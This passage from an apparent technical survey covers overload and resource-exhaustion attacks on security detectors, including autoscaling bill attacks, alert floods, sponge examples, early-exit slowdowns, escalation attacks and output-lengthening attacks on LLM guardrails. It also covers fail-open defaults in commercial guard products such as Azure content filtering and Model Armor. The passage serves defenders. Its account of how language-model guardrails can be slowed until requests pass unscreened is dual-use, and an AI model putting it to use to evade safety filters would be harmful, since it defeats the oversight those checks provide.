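In a *Yo-Yo attack*, the attacker runs up this bill by sending a burst of traffic just long enough for the defender's system to add copies, pausing until the system has removed them, and then repeating the cycle. Autoscaling systems usually wait longer before removing copies than before adding them, so the attacker spends more time idle than active. The regular rhythm makes the attack easy to spot.

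Chamberlain and colleagues tested an attacker who watches the system to decide when to attack. They ran a test web shop on Kubernetes, using one Intel i9-13900K processor and 64 gigabytes of memory. Simulated customers sent 36 requests per second for two hours. In the second hour, the attacker sent two-minute bursts at 5, 10 or 20 times the customers' rate whenever the number of service units in use was falling but still at least five. A unit is roughly one processor core or 4 gigabytes of memory. The table gives the number of units the shop would have paid for in the hour.

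| Customer traffic | Billing | No attack | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty | By the minute | 4.20 | 4.52 | 6.29 | 11.03 |
| Bursty | By rolling hourly average | 4.45 | 4.48 | 5.13 | 5.68 |
| Random | By the minute | 4.30 | 4.95 | 5.67 | 7.07 |
| Random | By rolling hourly average | 4.90 | 4.31 | 4.78 | 7.53 |

The strongest attack multiplied the bill by 2.6 when customer traffic was bursty and the provider charged by the minute. The attacker was active 60% of the time, so its traffic averaged 12 times that of the customers. Very few requests failed, so customers might not have noticed the attack. In the last row, bills were lower under the two weaker attacks than under no attack, which suggests that chance differences between runs were as large as the effect of a mild attack. When customers followed an on-off pattern, the shop never reached five units and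 the attacker never attacked.

The study also models mathematically when an attack is worthwhile for the attacker. The defender first chooses the cheapest rule for adding and removing machines, and an attacker who knows the rule then decides when to send traffic. If the provider charges a full hour for any machine that starts, the cheapest rule never shuts machines down. With no minimum charge and up to 64 small machines, far more than the customers needed, an attack was worthwhile only when 63 were running and the 400-place queue was almost full. With a minimum charge and three large machines, an attack at 10 times the customers' traffic was worthwhile whatever the state of the system.

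The second case resembles a large guard model that has to run on a few expensive machines. However, the economic model penalizes late requests much more heavily on large machines than on small ones, which probably explains part of the difference. It also assumes that an attacker uses 2 kilowatt-hours of electricity to send 50 requests. A real sender needs far less, so attacks are probably profitable more often than the economic model predicts.

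As a defence, Chamberlain and colleagues had the autoscaling system skip about half of its decisions at random. The bill fell by 9% with no attack and by 7% under the weakest one, but rose by 1% under the strongest. They tested this on a web shop, and a detector may not follow the same pattern. If an inline detector skipped a decision to add machines, requests would also wait longer. A limit on the number of machines caps the bill more reliably, but it gives the detector a fixed capacity again, which a large enough flood can exceed.

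### Floods where electricity is short

Extra machines help only if the data centre can power them. Many data centres contain more servers than their power supply could run at full load, because the servers are rarely all busy at once. When total power use approaches the limit, the operator's software slows the processors down.

Hou, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *When Power Oversubscription Meets Traffic Flood Attack*, tested a flood on a small rack of four 100-watt servers running an online shop. They limited the rack's total power to between 80% and 100% of what the servers could draw, and the processors could run at between 1.2 and 2.4 gigahertz. Requests that made the shop compute recommendations or sort data into groups used much more power than requests for plain text. When power was tight and the attack passed about 100 requests per second, the mean response time rose to 7.4 times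 normal and the 90th-percentile response time to 8.9 times normal.

The firewall in the test was triggered at 150 requests per second, so the slowdown could begin without triggering it. At 1,000 requests per second, the firewall intervened only after some power spikes had occurred. Here the flood lowers capacity as it raises the load, so the headroom formula gives too high a figure.

The rack had four servers and no learned detector. A detector on the same power budget would plausibly slow down too, perhaps even if the attacker flooded only a different service. Recommendation algorithms and neural networks both need a lot of computation, so flooding a large guard model might also raise power use at fairly low request rates.

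### Burying the analyst in alerts

An attacker can also use false alarms to flood the people who read a detector's alerts. In his lecture slides *Detecting Network Intruders in Real Time*, Paxson (2003) added this to his earlier list of attacks on the monitor. He called it discrediting the monitor, by making it "generate zillions of false alarms".

*Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Tedesco and Aickelin, describes Stick and Snot, two tools that flood a detector with false alerts by reading Snort's public rules and sending packets that match them. The FBI issued a warning about Stick in March 2001, before its release. Such a flood can fill the detector's disk, overwhelm the part of the program that records alerts, or leave analysts unable to find the real attacks among the fake ones. Tedesco and Aickelin note that an organisation can buy faster hardware to address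 the first two problems, but that its capacity to review alerts grows at most in proportion to the number of analysts.

They tested the effect with a recorded attack of 587,482 packets sent in 80 seconds. Their detector, running on a 667-megahertz laptop, raised 300,299 alerts and took 81 seconds to process the recording, so it could barely have kept up with the live traffic. When they limited alerts of that type to an initial ten and then one per second, it recorded 109 alerts and finished in 50 seconds. Handling alerts had taken more than a third of its time. However, the limit can also discard alerts from a genuine attack that triggers the same type of alert.

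Newer versions of Snort made Stick harder to use by ignoring TCP packets outside an established connection. The attacker then had to send at least three packets per alert and find a machine on the target network that would answer. A learned detector has no public list of rules to copy, which also makes the attack harder. But attackers can test inputs on a guard model with public weights, and it is not hard to guess what kind of prompt a guard model will flag.

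Email bombing works on the same principle and exhausts the victim's attention. The attacker signs the victim up for many newsletters so that one important message, such as a notice of a changed password or an unexpected payment, gets lost among them. A learned spam filter may not help much, since each newsletter is genuine and the filter can classify every one correctly.

### A flood as cover for a break-in

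The overload attack relies on a shortage of computing power, and Paxson's slides sum it up as "make it drop packets, sneak in". The flood and the break-in can also use different routes. An attacker could flood a company's website to keep its security staff busy, then log in elsewhere with a stolen password. This works even if the detector never misses a packet, provided that nobody has time to read its alerts.

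The slides also support Paxson's earlier point that a break-in rarely coincides with an overload unless the attacker arranges it. At Paxson's laboratory, the monitor blocked 40 to 70 network scans (automated searches for weak machines) a day. When blocking failed, a break-in followed after four hours on average. At that rate, the chance of a break-in during a six-minute outage is about 2.5%.

Neither Paxson's slides nor Tedesco and Aickelin's paper describes a real break-in that a flood concealed. Stick was a real program and the flood against the Munich chat server did happen, but the attackers in Munich were targeting the server, not the monitor. Both cases also predate the kind of learned detectors that now protect websites and chatbots. A successful concealment would be hard to recognise, because an investigator who finds a break-in that happened while the monitor was dropping packets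 still has to rule out coincidence.

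## Inputs that make a detector do more work

An attacker can overload a detector with a flood of requests, or with far fewer requests that each take unusually long to judge. *Amplification* is the ratio of the work such an input causes to the work an ordinary input causes. At peak load, the example detector can handle 1,000 more ordinary requests per second, so 100 inputs per second with an amplification of 10 would use up that spare capacity. These inputs can be valid and of normal size, so they often pass the limits on request rate and size that stop a flood, as Gu and colleagues note in their survey.

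### Worst cases in ordinary programs

Many programs store and search data with methods that are fast on average but very slow on rare inputs, which an attacker can send on purpose. *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) demonstrated this attack on hash tables. A hash table spreads its entries over many slots so that a lookup checks only one or two of them, and the program computes each entry's slot from its content. An attacker who knows the formula can choose entries that all land in the same slot, which turns the table into one long list. Storing 10,000 such entries takes about 50 million comparisons, compared with about 10,000 for well-spread entries, because each new entry is compared with every earlier one.

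One of Crosby and Wallach's targets was Bro, Paxson's monitor. They sent a dedicated Bro server carefully chosen packets, using less bandwidth than a typical dial-up modem. Such a modem carried at most 56 kilobits per second, less than a four-hundredth of the 24 megabits in the earlier example of forged connections. After six minutes the server was using all its processor time and dropping as much as 71% of its traffic. Crosby and Wallach proposed universal hashing as a remedy. The program picks its formula at random, so an attacker can't predict which entries will collide. They found it about as fast as the usual formulas and provably secure against these attacks.

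Snort had a similar weakness in how it matched its rules. A rule can list several conditions, such as one piece of text followed by another. When a later condition fails, a matching program may look for another place where the earlier condition holds and try again. This usually ends quickly, but four conditions that can each hold in 30 places give up to 810,000 combinations.

In 2006, Smith, Estan and Jha used this behaviour in *Backtracking Algorithmic Complexity Attacks Against a NIDS* to make Snort take up to 1.5 million times as long to process a packet. At that factor, a packet that normally takes 10 microseconds would take 15 seconds. They also changed the matching method so that the attack no longer worked. GCVE (2007), a public database of software flaws, lists versions of Snort before 2.6.1 as vulnerable and gives the effects as processor consumption and "detection outage", the condition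 Paxson's overload attacker wants to create.

Neither attack involved a trained model. But a learned detector for network traffic also tracks connections in tables and may search packets for text, so it has the same weakness if its programmers chose algorithms with a bad worst case.

### When a neural network's cost depends on the input

An ordinary neural network performs the same multiplications and additions on every input of a given size. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2026) suggests that this makes it hard to find one reusable pattern that slows such a network on any input. It cites Phantom Sponges, an attack on software that finds objects in camera images, which targeted a later processing step after attempts to slow the network itself failed. The work a random forest does varies a little more, because an input may take a longer or shorter route through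 each tree, but no route is longer than the tree's depth.

The amount of work a detector does depends on the input when designers add shortcuts for easy inputs, or when the model generates text with no fixed length. Shortcuts reduce the average work, and operators buy enough hardware for that average. An attacker who forces inputs down the longest route removes this saving. The amplification can't exceed the ratio of the longest route to the average one, so a shortcut that cuts average work to a quarter allows at most fourfold amplification.

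A longer input also uses more resources, but the attacker has to send the extra length. In their survey, Gu and colleagues distinguish this from amplification. They recommend comparing a crafted input with ordinary inputs of the same length, on the same model and hardware, and dividing its resource use by the median for the ordinary inputs. Most published amplification factors use other baselines, so comparisons between studies are rough.

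### Activations that hardware can skip

Many of the intermediate values in a neural network, called activations, are zero, and some specialised chips save time and energy by skipping multiplications by zero. Shumailov and colleagues introduced *sponge examples* at the start of this decade, in part to reduce this saving with inputs that produce few zeros. If half the activations are normally zero and the chip skips them all, removing the zeros can at most double the work. Ordinary software for graphics processors generally doesn't skip scattered zeros, so removing them doesn't add work for a guard model running on such a processor.

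The figures that made sponge examples famous are much larger than a doubling. The survey by Gu and colleagues reports that they raised energy use and delay on language models to about 30 times the normal level, and slowed a commercial translation service from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. Shumailov and colleagues attributed most of that increase to the number of word fragments the models had to read and write, and a smaller part to zeros. Sponge examples had a weaker effect on image models. A later team could not reproduce the original results, and measured at most about 3% more energy on the image classifiers it tested.

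Skipping matters much more in spiking neural networks, whose neurons send a signal only when their accumulated input crosses a threshold. On chips built for these networks, a silent neuron adds almost no work. Raptis and Stratigopoulos attacked three such networks, which recognised sounds, hand gestures, and digits seen by an event camera. When they tailored their changes to each input, the number of operations rose to between 1.5 and 2.6 times normal, while at least 98% of predictions stayed the same. Tailoring the changes to a single gesture recording took about four minutes on a data-centre processor, which is too slow for a live stream.

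Raptis and Stratigopoulos also computed one fixed pattern in about a minute and applied it to every input, which raised the work by only 9% to 24%. According to the survey, this version left 73% to 91% of predictions unchanged. They estimated energy from a published per-operation figure for Intel's Loihi chip, without measuring a chip. Their attacker wants to drain a battery while the answers still arrive on time, so the result is more relevant to a defender's energy use than to late verdicts.

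An attacker who takes part in training can build the extra work into the model instead. The survey describes an attack called sponge poisoning, in which an attacker who controlled 5% to 15% of the training updates raised energy use by up to 57% in a chip simulator and lowered accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. Every input then takes more energy to process, so an operator would not detect the attack by comparing today's inputs with last week's.

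### Networks that stop early when confident

A multi-exit network has small classifiers attached after several of its layers. Each produces probabilities for the possible answers, and if they favour one answer strongly enough, the network stops there. Easy inputs exit after a few layers, and only hard ones run through all of them.

In the early 2020s Hong and colleagues built DeepSloth, which changes images slightly so that no early classifier reaches its threshold. It removed 90% to 100% of the benefit of early exits, by a standard measure of the work they save. In one test, a small device held a network's first layers and a cloud server held the rest. On one dataset, the attack sent 96% of images to the cloud and raised the average delay from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds. On another, it sent 99.97% to the cloud and raised the average delay from 7.4 to about 11 milliseconds.

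The slowdown factors are about 22 and 1.5, although the attacked system was equally slow on both datasets. They differ because far more images from the first dataset exited early without the attack, which made its baseline faster. The attacked system would have met a 20-millisecond deadline on both.

When the attacker had full access to the neural network, DeepSloth reduced accuracy by 75% to 99%, so an operator who checked a sample of verdicts would have seen that something was wrong. Changing each image took the attacker about 2 milliseconds of computing. DeepSloth is one of the few attacks whose developers reported how much computing the attacker needs.

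Later teams applied the idea to BERT and similar small language models, which classify text and so resemble a spam filter more than an image model does. One attack made them up to five times slower. Another team found that ordinary attacks, designed only to produce wrong answers, also slowed these models down.

Studies differ on whether training a model on altered text defends against these attacks. One group trained a multi-exit BERT on inputs with randomly swapped or replaced words. Under attack, it then exited after about 6 layers on average instead of 11.5, no later than without an attack, but its accuracy on ordinary text fell by 8 to 18 percentage points. A separate audit of three exit mechanisms found that this kind of training failed and that passing the text through a conversational model first worked better. For a detector, that extra step would add a second model's work to every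 request.

### The expensive stage of a two-stage detector

In a two-stage detector, a fast model classifies most inputs and passes the uncertain ones to a slower model or a person. The operator gives the second stage enough capacity for the usual share of uncertain inputs, plus a margin. An attacker can use up that margin by sending inputs that the first model can't classify confidently, regardless of how the second stage then classifies them.

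Suppose the example detector becomes the fast first stage of a two-stage system. At the peak, it receives 9,000 requests per second and normally escalates 4% of them, or 360, to a slower second stage that can inspect 450 per second, or 5% of the traffic. If 1,500 of the 9,000 requests come from an attacker and the first stage escalates all of them, while still escalating 4% of the other 7,500, the second stage receives 1,800 requests per second, four times what it can inspect.

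The backlog at the compute-heavy second stage grows by 1,350 requests per second. After a minute, 81,000 requests are queued, and a newly escalated one waits three minutes. If the attack stops then and traffic returns to normal, the second stage has only 90 requests per second of spare capacity, so clearing the backlog takes another 15 minutes. Throughout, the first stage stays below its limit of 10,000 requests per second and the total request count looks normal for the evening, so an alarm based on that count does not go off.

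Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues measured this kind of attack on images in *GateDrain* (2026). Zonghua Gu is also the first author of the survey. Their system follows a published design in which a small network on a cheap local computer takes 1.3 milliseconds per image and a large one in the cloud takes 27.4 milliseconds. Both sort pictures into 100 classes. The system accepts the small network's answer if the probability of its top class exceeds that of the runner-up by at least 0.72, and otherwise sends the image to the cloud.

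The attackers could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255 and aimed to bring the two highest probabilities closer together.

| What the attacker has | Escalated without attack | Escalated under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the small network | 46.3% | 99.9% |
| Only the knowledge of whether an image escalated, with up to 31 tries per image | 46.3% | 88.5% |
| A similar network to practise on | 46.3% | 69.4% |
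| One fixed pattern added to every image | 45.9% | 78.8% |

The second row matters most for a detector that outsiders can query. An attacker could probably tell from the response time whether an image escalated, since the large network takes about twenty times as long. Gu and colleagues did not test whether ordinary variation in network delay would hide that difference. With full access, much smaller changes of half a step out of 255 escalated nearly every image, while random noise of that size had almost no effect.

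They then simulated the cloud queue using measured computing times. Fifty clients each sent one image per second, and the large network could process 36.5 per second. With no attack, it was busy 63% of the time, and 99% of legitimate escalated requests finished within about 166 milliseconds. When half of the clients sent altered images, the total number of requests stayed the same, but the large network reached its limit and the 99th-percentile delay rose to 1,737 milliseconds. The average computing time per request only doubled, and the rest of the increase in delay came from waiting in the queue.

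The tenfold rise in delay depends on how the requests arrive. Under other arrival patterns, the same attack multiplied the delay by between 2.3 and 12.8, mainly because the delay without an attack varied so much. The simulation leaves out network delay and processes images one at a time, while a real server would probably gain some capacity from batching. The large network's accuracy also fell from 90.6% to 82.4% on the altered images.

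The study gives a formula for the share of traffic an attacker needs in order to fill the expensive stage. Write S for the share of all traffic that this stage can handle, q for the share of ordinary inputs that escalate, and p for the share of crafted inputs that escalate. The attacker then needs

(S − q)/(p − q)

of the traffic. In the simulation S is 0.73, q is 0.46 and p is practically 1, which gives one half. In the two-stage example above, S is 0.05 and q is 0.04, which gives about 1%, or 94 requests per second. Flooding the cheap stage at the peak would take 1,000.

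A security detector that rarely escalates is therefore much easier to overload than the image system in GateDrain. Escalating rarely saves money, but a crafted input can then give the expensive stage 25 times as much work as an average one, compared with 2.2 times in GateDrain. If that stage is six people who each spend five minutes per payment, one crafted payment every 50 seconds keeps all of them busy.

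The attacker may not need to alter any images. Because 46% of ordinary images already escalated, an attacker who can choose which image to send could draw eight at random and find at least one that escalates more than 99% of the time. At an escalation rate of 4%, eight draws would succeed only about 28% of the time, and a 90% chance of success would take 57 draws. That is still little effort if the attacker can send the same image, or near copies of it, many times.

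Cleaning the images before they reached the small network helped little. Gu and colleagues tried twelve settings of common methods, such as compressing the image or adding noise. Against an attacker who didn't know about the cleaning, the best setting reduced escalation from 99.9% to 85.6%. An attacker who took the cleaning into account restored it to at least 99.8% under every setting. Some settings also made the small network less certain about ordinary images, which raised escalation by up to 7.5 percentage points with no attacker present. The study's own defence, Bounded Escalation, limits how many escalated requests the cloud accepts, regardless of the images' content.

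### Models that write text before the verdict

A language model generates its reply one word fragment, or token, at a time, and each token takes another round of computing. The model stops when it produces an end marker or reaches a limit the operator has set. The amount of computing therefore depends on the length of the reply, which depends on the input.

An attacker can do little to lengthen the reply of a guard model that writes only "unsafe" and the name of a category. A guard that writes out its reasoning first gives longer replies, and its token limit is much further above its usual reply length. If the usual reply is 300 tokens and the limit is 4,096, an attacker can make the reply almost 14 times as long. This attack does not work on GLiGuard, which writes no text.

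Researchers first demonstrated the effect on translation models, some years before companies ran language models as guards. According to Gu and colleagues, changing one character or token in a sentence made three public translation systems take between 1.9 and 32 times as long on an ordinary processor. Much of the slowdown was possible because the models had high token limits. Of 1,455 public translation models, 1,370 had a limit of 500 to 600 tokens, so a model that failed to stop could keep generating text far beyond the length of a typical translation.

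A later attack made open chat models write 2 to 13 times as much as usual. Inputs made for one model also made the replies of models fine-tuned from it 1.5 to 2.5 times as long. That could matter for guard models, which developers often build by fine-tuning a public model.

Reasoning models can produce even longer replies because they write out long intermediate steps. One attack made them produce an average of 18,759 tokens, 6 to 7 times as many as ordinary questions did. Its developers also reported a factor of 287, which is the ratio of the reply's length to that of the attacker's prompt. The smaller factor is more useful to an operator estimating how much capacity the attack would take.

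A 2026 study in the survey found the same weakness in language-model guardrails. Some inputs made them write 13 to 63 times as much as usual and take up to 148 times as long to respond.

### Files and network traffic

The survey by Gu and colleagues tabulates 40 representative attacks, of which only the guardrail study targets a security detector. Because the tables are a selection, this doesn't establish whether anyone has slowed a learned malware or traffic classifier.

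Rosenberg and colleagues give several reasons why attacks on image models don't carry over directly to security detectors. An attacker can make a pixel slightly darker, but can't slightly change an instruction to write a file. Replacing it with an instruction to read a file changes what the program does, and changing an arbitrary byte may crash the program. Network packets must also keep a valid structure. DeepSloth and most versions of GateDrain rely on many tiny changes, so an attacker would need another way to make a malware classifier uncertain. Rosenberg and colleagues mention that adding text to the end of a program file is comparatively easy.

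These obstacles are probably smaller for an attacker who wants to slow a detector than for one who wants to fool it. A malicious program that evades a classifier must still work to be useful, but a file sent to keep the classifier busy only has to be valid enough to reach the compute-intensive step. The attacker can send the working program separately while the detector is behind.

Program files also range from several kilobytes to several gigabytes, whereas an image classifier shrinks or crops every picture to one size. A malware classifier could cap its computation by reading only the first part of each file. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this approach with a harmless 100-megabyte program into which an attacker inserts harmful code near the end. If the classifier reads only the part before the inserted code, it receives the same input for both versions and can't tell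 them apart.

### From one stage to the whole pipeline

Researchers usually measure amplification on a single model, but a deadline applies to the whole path from request to verdict. Suppose the path normally takes time T, and one stage accounts for a share f of it. If an attack makes that stage A times slower and the other stages keep their usual speed, the whole path slows by a factor of

1 + f(A − 1).

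Gu and colleagues derive from this the condition for missing a deadline D:

A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f.

If a detector normally reaches a verdict in 40 milliseconds and its model accounts for 30% of that time, the model takes 12 milliseconds and the other stages take 28. With a deadline of 100 milliseconds, an attack has to slow the model more than sixfold, to over 72 milliseconds, to make the verdict late. A fivefold slowdown delays the verdict to 88 milliseconds, which still meets the deadline.

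The slowdown an attack needs depends strongly on f, the model's share of the total time. An attack must slow the model by a factor of more than 31 if f is 5%, but a factor of 2.7 is enough if f is 90%. A large guard model is close to the 90% case. ML Defender is an extreme example of a low f, because its model takes only 0.5 microseconds per connection, and even a thousandfold slowdown would add only half a millisecond.

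Experiments on vehicle software show the same dilution. An attack on the component that tracks objects between camera images slowed tracking by an average factor of 454, but the whole camera system by a factor of only 28. By the formula, tracking would normally take about 6% of the system's time. A different attack multiplied the number of candidate objects that one step had to sort through by about 188, and the total delay by 2.7.

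Some amplified steps also have a maximum workload. Monteuuis and colleagues re-examined four attacks on object-finding software, using 15 models and 7 hardware platforms. Each model limits the number of candidates it passes on, to 25,000 in one version and 8,000 in a later one. They concluded from timing tests that a graphics processor could sort that many within a time budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds. On a slower ordinary processor, the older version's limit was high enough to allow a 2-second delay. The attacks also failed to carry over from one model version to another, so an operator who updates a model may unknowingly undo an attacker's preparation.

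The formula describes a single request and leaves out time spent waiting in a queue. An attack can use up the detector's capacity even if no crafted request would be late on its own. In the 40-millisecond example, slowing the model fivefold makes each crafted input take 2.2 times the usual work. If the same processors run every stage, 455 such inputs per second use up the spare capacity at the peak, which is 1,000 ordinary inputs per second, and everyone's verdicts are then late.

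Giving the model its own machines makes this worse. Suppose those machines can also inspect 10,000 ordinary requests per second and receive 9,000. Each crafted input then uses as much of their capacity as five ordinary requests, so 200 per second are enough to use up the spare capacity. The escalation attack in GateDrain also worked by filling a queue shared with other users.

The share f is also not always fixed. In some systems the first model's output determines which other models run and how much work they get, for example when a detector unpacks an archive and scans every file inside. An attack called AESOP, which the survey describes, targets the choice of route instead of any single model. On the same inputs, it increased computation by a factor of 2,407, compared with 117 for the strongest attack on a single model. The team then added batching, limited queues and confidence thresholds,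 as a production system might have. With these in place, the attack either cut throughput from 0.578 to 0.006 inputs per second or forced the pipeline to discard 96.7% of its data.

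## What a detector does when it cannot keep up

Suppose an attacker sends the example detector 11,000 requests per second at the peak, when legitimate users are sending 9,000. The detector can inspect 10,000 of these 20,000 requests each second, and it catches 95% of the harmful requests it inspects. Most of the attacker's traffic may be harmless filler, so the percentages below refer only to the harmful requests hidden in it. The *effective detection rate* is the share of harmful requests that the detector catches, counting the ones it never inspects as missed.

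The operator can queue everything, skip requests at random, inspect a planned sample, send the overflow to a smaller model, let requests without a verdict through (fail open), or refuse them (fail closed). The operator may need more than one of these, since a queue with a deadline also needs a rule for late verdicts.

### Queueing everything

Without a deadline, the queue grows by 10,000 requests per second, and the wait for a new request grows by one second for every second of the attack. The detector still checks every request and catches 95% of harmful ones, so the attack doesn't help an attacker get a harmful request past it. But it does delay legitimate users. After a one-minute attack, a new request waits a minute, and the queue takes another ten minutes to clear. Hardly anyone waits a minute for a web page, so an attacker who wants to shut out users has succeeded.

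A deadline limits the wait but can make nearly every verdict useless. At this load, the wait reaches the 20-millisecond deadline within 20 milliseconds of the start of the attack. If the detector then works through the queue in order of arrival, every request it reaches has already expired. Discarding expired requests first helps only a little, because the oldest one left is about to expire and its inspection usually finishes too late.

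The outcome then depends on how the system handles requests whose verdicts arrive late. If it lets them through, the effective detection rate falls to almost zero even though the detector is running at full speed. If it blocks them, it turns away nearly all of the 9,000 legitimate requests per second. It would do better to skip half the requests and inspect the other half in time.

### Skipping and sampling

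If the detector skips requests at random once it reaches capacity, it inspects half of the 20,000 and catches 0.5 × 95%, or 47.5%, of the harmful ones. The system doesn't delay any requests or refuse any for lack of a verdict. The harm falls on the victims of the attacks it misses, such as the owner of a stolen card.

The flood raises a harmful request's chance of getting through from 5% to 52.5%. The chance of at least one success in three independent tries rises from 14% to 89%. The effective detection rate is 95% × C/L, where L is the total load, so the attacker must double the total traffic to halve the rate again. Lowering it to 9.5% at the peak would take 91,000 attack requests per second.

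Skipping requests at random at least prevents the attacker from controlling which ones escape inspection. Dreger and colleagues describe how Snort applies the same idea to memory, deleting its records of some connections at random when it reaches its limit on simultaneous connections.

With a planned sample, the operator fixes the share of requests to inspect in advance. A 40% sample of 20,000 requests is 8,000, which the detector can handle in time, and it catches 38% of the harmful ones. But the same rule applies in quiet hours, when the detector could inspect all 4,000 requests per second but skips 2,400 of them. An attacker then gets through 62% of the time without sending a flood. Adjusting the sample to the load removes this weakness and brings the detection rate under attack back to 47.5%.

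A random sample also lets the operator estimate how many harmful requests got through. If the detector finds 95 harmful requests in the half it inspects, about 100 probably passed in the other half. The operator can use that estimate to decide how urgently to add capacity, or whether to go back through the logs. A sample that follows a pattern, such as every second request from an address, does not give a reliable estimate, because an attacker who works out the pattern can send the harmful requests in the gaps.

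### A smaller model for the overflow

Suppose a smaller model that catches 80% of harmful requests classifies the 10,000 requests per second that the main model can't handle. The effective detection rate is then 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80%, or 87.5%, and the attacker's chance of at least one success in three tries is 33% instead of 89%.

This works only if the smaller model has its own capacity. If the two models share hardware and the smaller one needs a quarter as much computation per request, the main model can handle only 6,667 requests per second and the smaller one handles the other 13,333, for a rate of 85%. If the smaller model needs half as much, it has to handle every request, and the rate is 80%. If it needs more than half, it can't keep up either.

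The 80% is an average over harmful requests. An attacker who has found an input that always fools the smaller model can flood the detector and send copies of that input. About half the copies go to the smaller model and pass, so the detector catches 47.5% of them, no better than with random skipping. The smaller model may also block more legitimate requests. If it wrongly flags 1% of them instead of 0.1%, it blocks 45 of the 4,500 it judges each second.

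### Refusing the overflow

A system that fails closed refuses the requests its detector can't inspect. If it picks which requests to refuse at random, it turns away 4,500 legitimate requests per second. A harmful request passes only if the detector inspects it and misses it, which happens 2.5% of the time, half as often as without the flood. The flood therefore makes it harder for an attacker to get a harmful request past the detector.

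Failing closed greatly helps an attacker who wants to shut out users, because it makes the whole service as easy to overload as its detector. The flood of 11,000 requests per second may be far too small to strain the website itself, yet it turns away half the customers.

Refused customers often try again, but retries stay under control if the system refuses customers immediately, because the detector then inspects only requests from customers who are still waiting. When the flood stops, the detector can inspect 10,000 requests per second while 9,000 new customers arrive each second, so the retries die away. In the earlier example, late verdicts wasted that capacity, so retries kept the detector overloaded.

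The table compares the responses, leaving out false alarms.

| Response to 20,000 requests per second | Effective detection rate | Harmful requests let through | Legitimate requests refused per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue everything, no deadline | 95% | 5% | 0, but the wait keeps growing |
| First-come queue with a deadline, fail open | almost 0 | almost all | 0 |
| First-come queue with a deadline, fail closed | almost 0 | almost none | almost 9,000 |
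| Skip at random, fail open | 47.5% | 52.5% | 0 |
| Fixed 40% sample, fail open | 38% | 62% | 0 |
| Smaller model with its own capacity | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0 |
| Refuse at random, fail closed | 47.5% | 2.5% | 4,500 |

The effective detection rate does not distinguish random skipping from random refusal, although they have opposite effects on users and attackers. An operator also needs to look at the last two columns.

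### Firewalls with models in the cloud

Some firewalls send suspicious traffic to larger models in the vendor's cloud and hold it until a verdict comes back. The operator sets how long the firewall waits and what it does when time runs out. In Palo Alto Networks' firewalls, the default limit for inline malware analysis is 30 seconds, according to the manual page *Device > Setup > Content-ID* as of December 2025. Checks on DNS, the system that translates site names into addresses, have a default limit of 100 milliseconds, after which the firewall releases the DNS response to the user unchecked. When malware analysis reaches its limit, the firewall lets the traffic through if the "Allow on Max Latency" setting is on and blocks it if the setting is off.

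A related manual page, Palo Alto Networks' *Configure Inline Cloud Analysis (PAN-OS & Panorama)*, describes the same setting, as of June 2026, for models that look for spyware, stolen-data channels and attempts to inject commands. Neither page gives the setting's default. When these models detect a threat, their default response is an alert, which logs the traffic and lets it pass. Until the operator chooses a stricter action, detected threats pass anyway, so a timeout that lets traffic through loses only the log entry.

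The December page is clearer about full queues. The firewall holds up to 64 pieces of a TCP connection for content inspection. When the queue is full, it forwards further pieces uninspected by default. If inspection stalls, a single download at 100 megabits per second fills the queue with 64 full-sized pieces in about 7 milliseconds. Palo Alto Networks recommends switching this behaviour off for maximum security, but warns that doing so can slow or break some applications, particularly on busy networks. By default, the firewall does not forward uninspected pieces during the step that identifies which application the traffic belongs to.

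The company's default thus conflicts with its advice and favors availability. A firewall that breaks a customer's applications on the first day probably generates more complaints than one that skips an inspection without anyone noticing.

### Filters and gateways for language models

Microsoft runs prompts and replies on its Azure OpenAI service through classification models that look for categories such as violence and self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* (as of April 2026), if the filter is down or can't finish in time, "your request still completes without content filtering". The response carries the usual success code, with an error message in a field that reports filter results. Microsoft advises developers to check that field, which lets them discard unfiltered replies and so make the application fail closed. A developer who checks only the success code won't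 know that the filter didn't run.

Google's screening service, Model Armor, behaves differently depending on how a customer connects to it. A customer who attaches it to a load balancer (which spreads requests over servers) sets a timeout between 10 and 1,000 milliseconds, according to Google Cloud's *Configure an extension to call a Google service*, as of August 2026. Model Armor usually takes about 250 milliseconds, so even the longest timeout allows only a fourfold slowdown. By default the load balancer fails closed and returns an error, but Google Cloud's sample configurations set it to fail open.

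Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* warned in February 2026 that requests on that platform continue unscreened if Model Armor is unreachable or has an error. For Discovery Engine, Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API* listed rejecting the request as the default in June 2026. A company that uses both products could therefore have the same guard let requests through in one and block them in the other when it fails. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* pointed out in July 2026 that a normal answer without a block signal doesn't prove that screening ran. It recommends logging skipped checks separately from clean verdicts.

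Companies that use several language models often send requests through a gateway, a program that forwards them and calls guard models on the way. LiteLLM is one such gateway, and its documentation has pages on two guards, Vigil Guard and PromptGuard. Fiddler offers a guard service that plugs into the same gateway. Mend publishes a library that adds checks directly to an application, and Acteon, a small project, can submit automated actions to a language model for approval. API7's *Guardrail Behavior* covers the company's own gateway.

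| Product | Default when a check doesn't complete | Documentation as of |
|---|---|---|
| API7 gateway | Blocks since version 0.11.0, let through before | Undated |
| LiteLLM with Vigil Guard | Blocks if the guard is unreachable | June 2026 |
| LiteLLM with PromptGuard | Blocks if the guard is unreachable | April 2026 |
| Fiddler, guard unreachable | Blocks | July 2026 |
| Fiddler, a check times out or fails | Lets through | July 2026 |
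| Mend library | Lets through | May 2026 |
| Acteon | Blocks | April 2026 |

Most of these products block by default, but several of the entries describe a guard that can't be reached, and an overload attack may instead leave the guard reachable but slow. Fiddler handles these two cases differently by default. It fails closed when the network connection breaks and fails open when the detector takes too long to answer, so an attacker who slows the detector without cutting it off gets the request through. An operator can prevent this by changing one setting.

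API7's change of default also affects operators who never configured the failure mode. In the open-source version, a guard without that setting let requests through when it failed before the upgrade, and blocks them afterwards. For simple keyword and personal-data checks, the upgrade can have the opposite effect. The fail-open setting used to do nothing for those checks, but an operator may have switched it on anyway. After the upgrade, that setting makes the gateway let through content the checks can't read. API7 advises operators to review such settings before upgrading.

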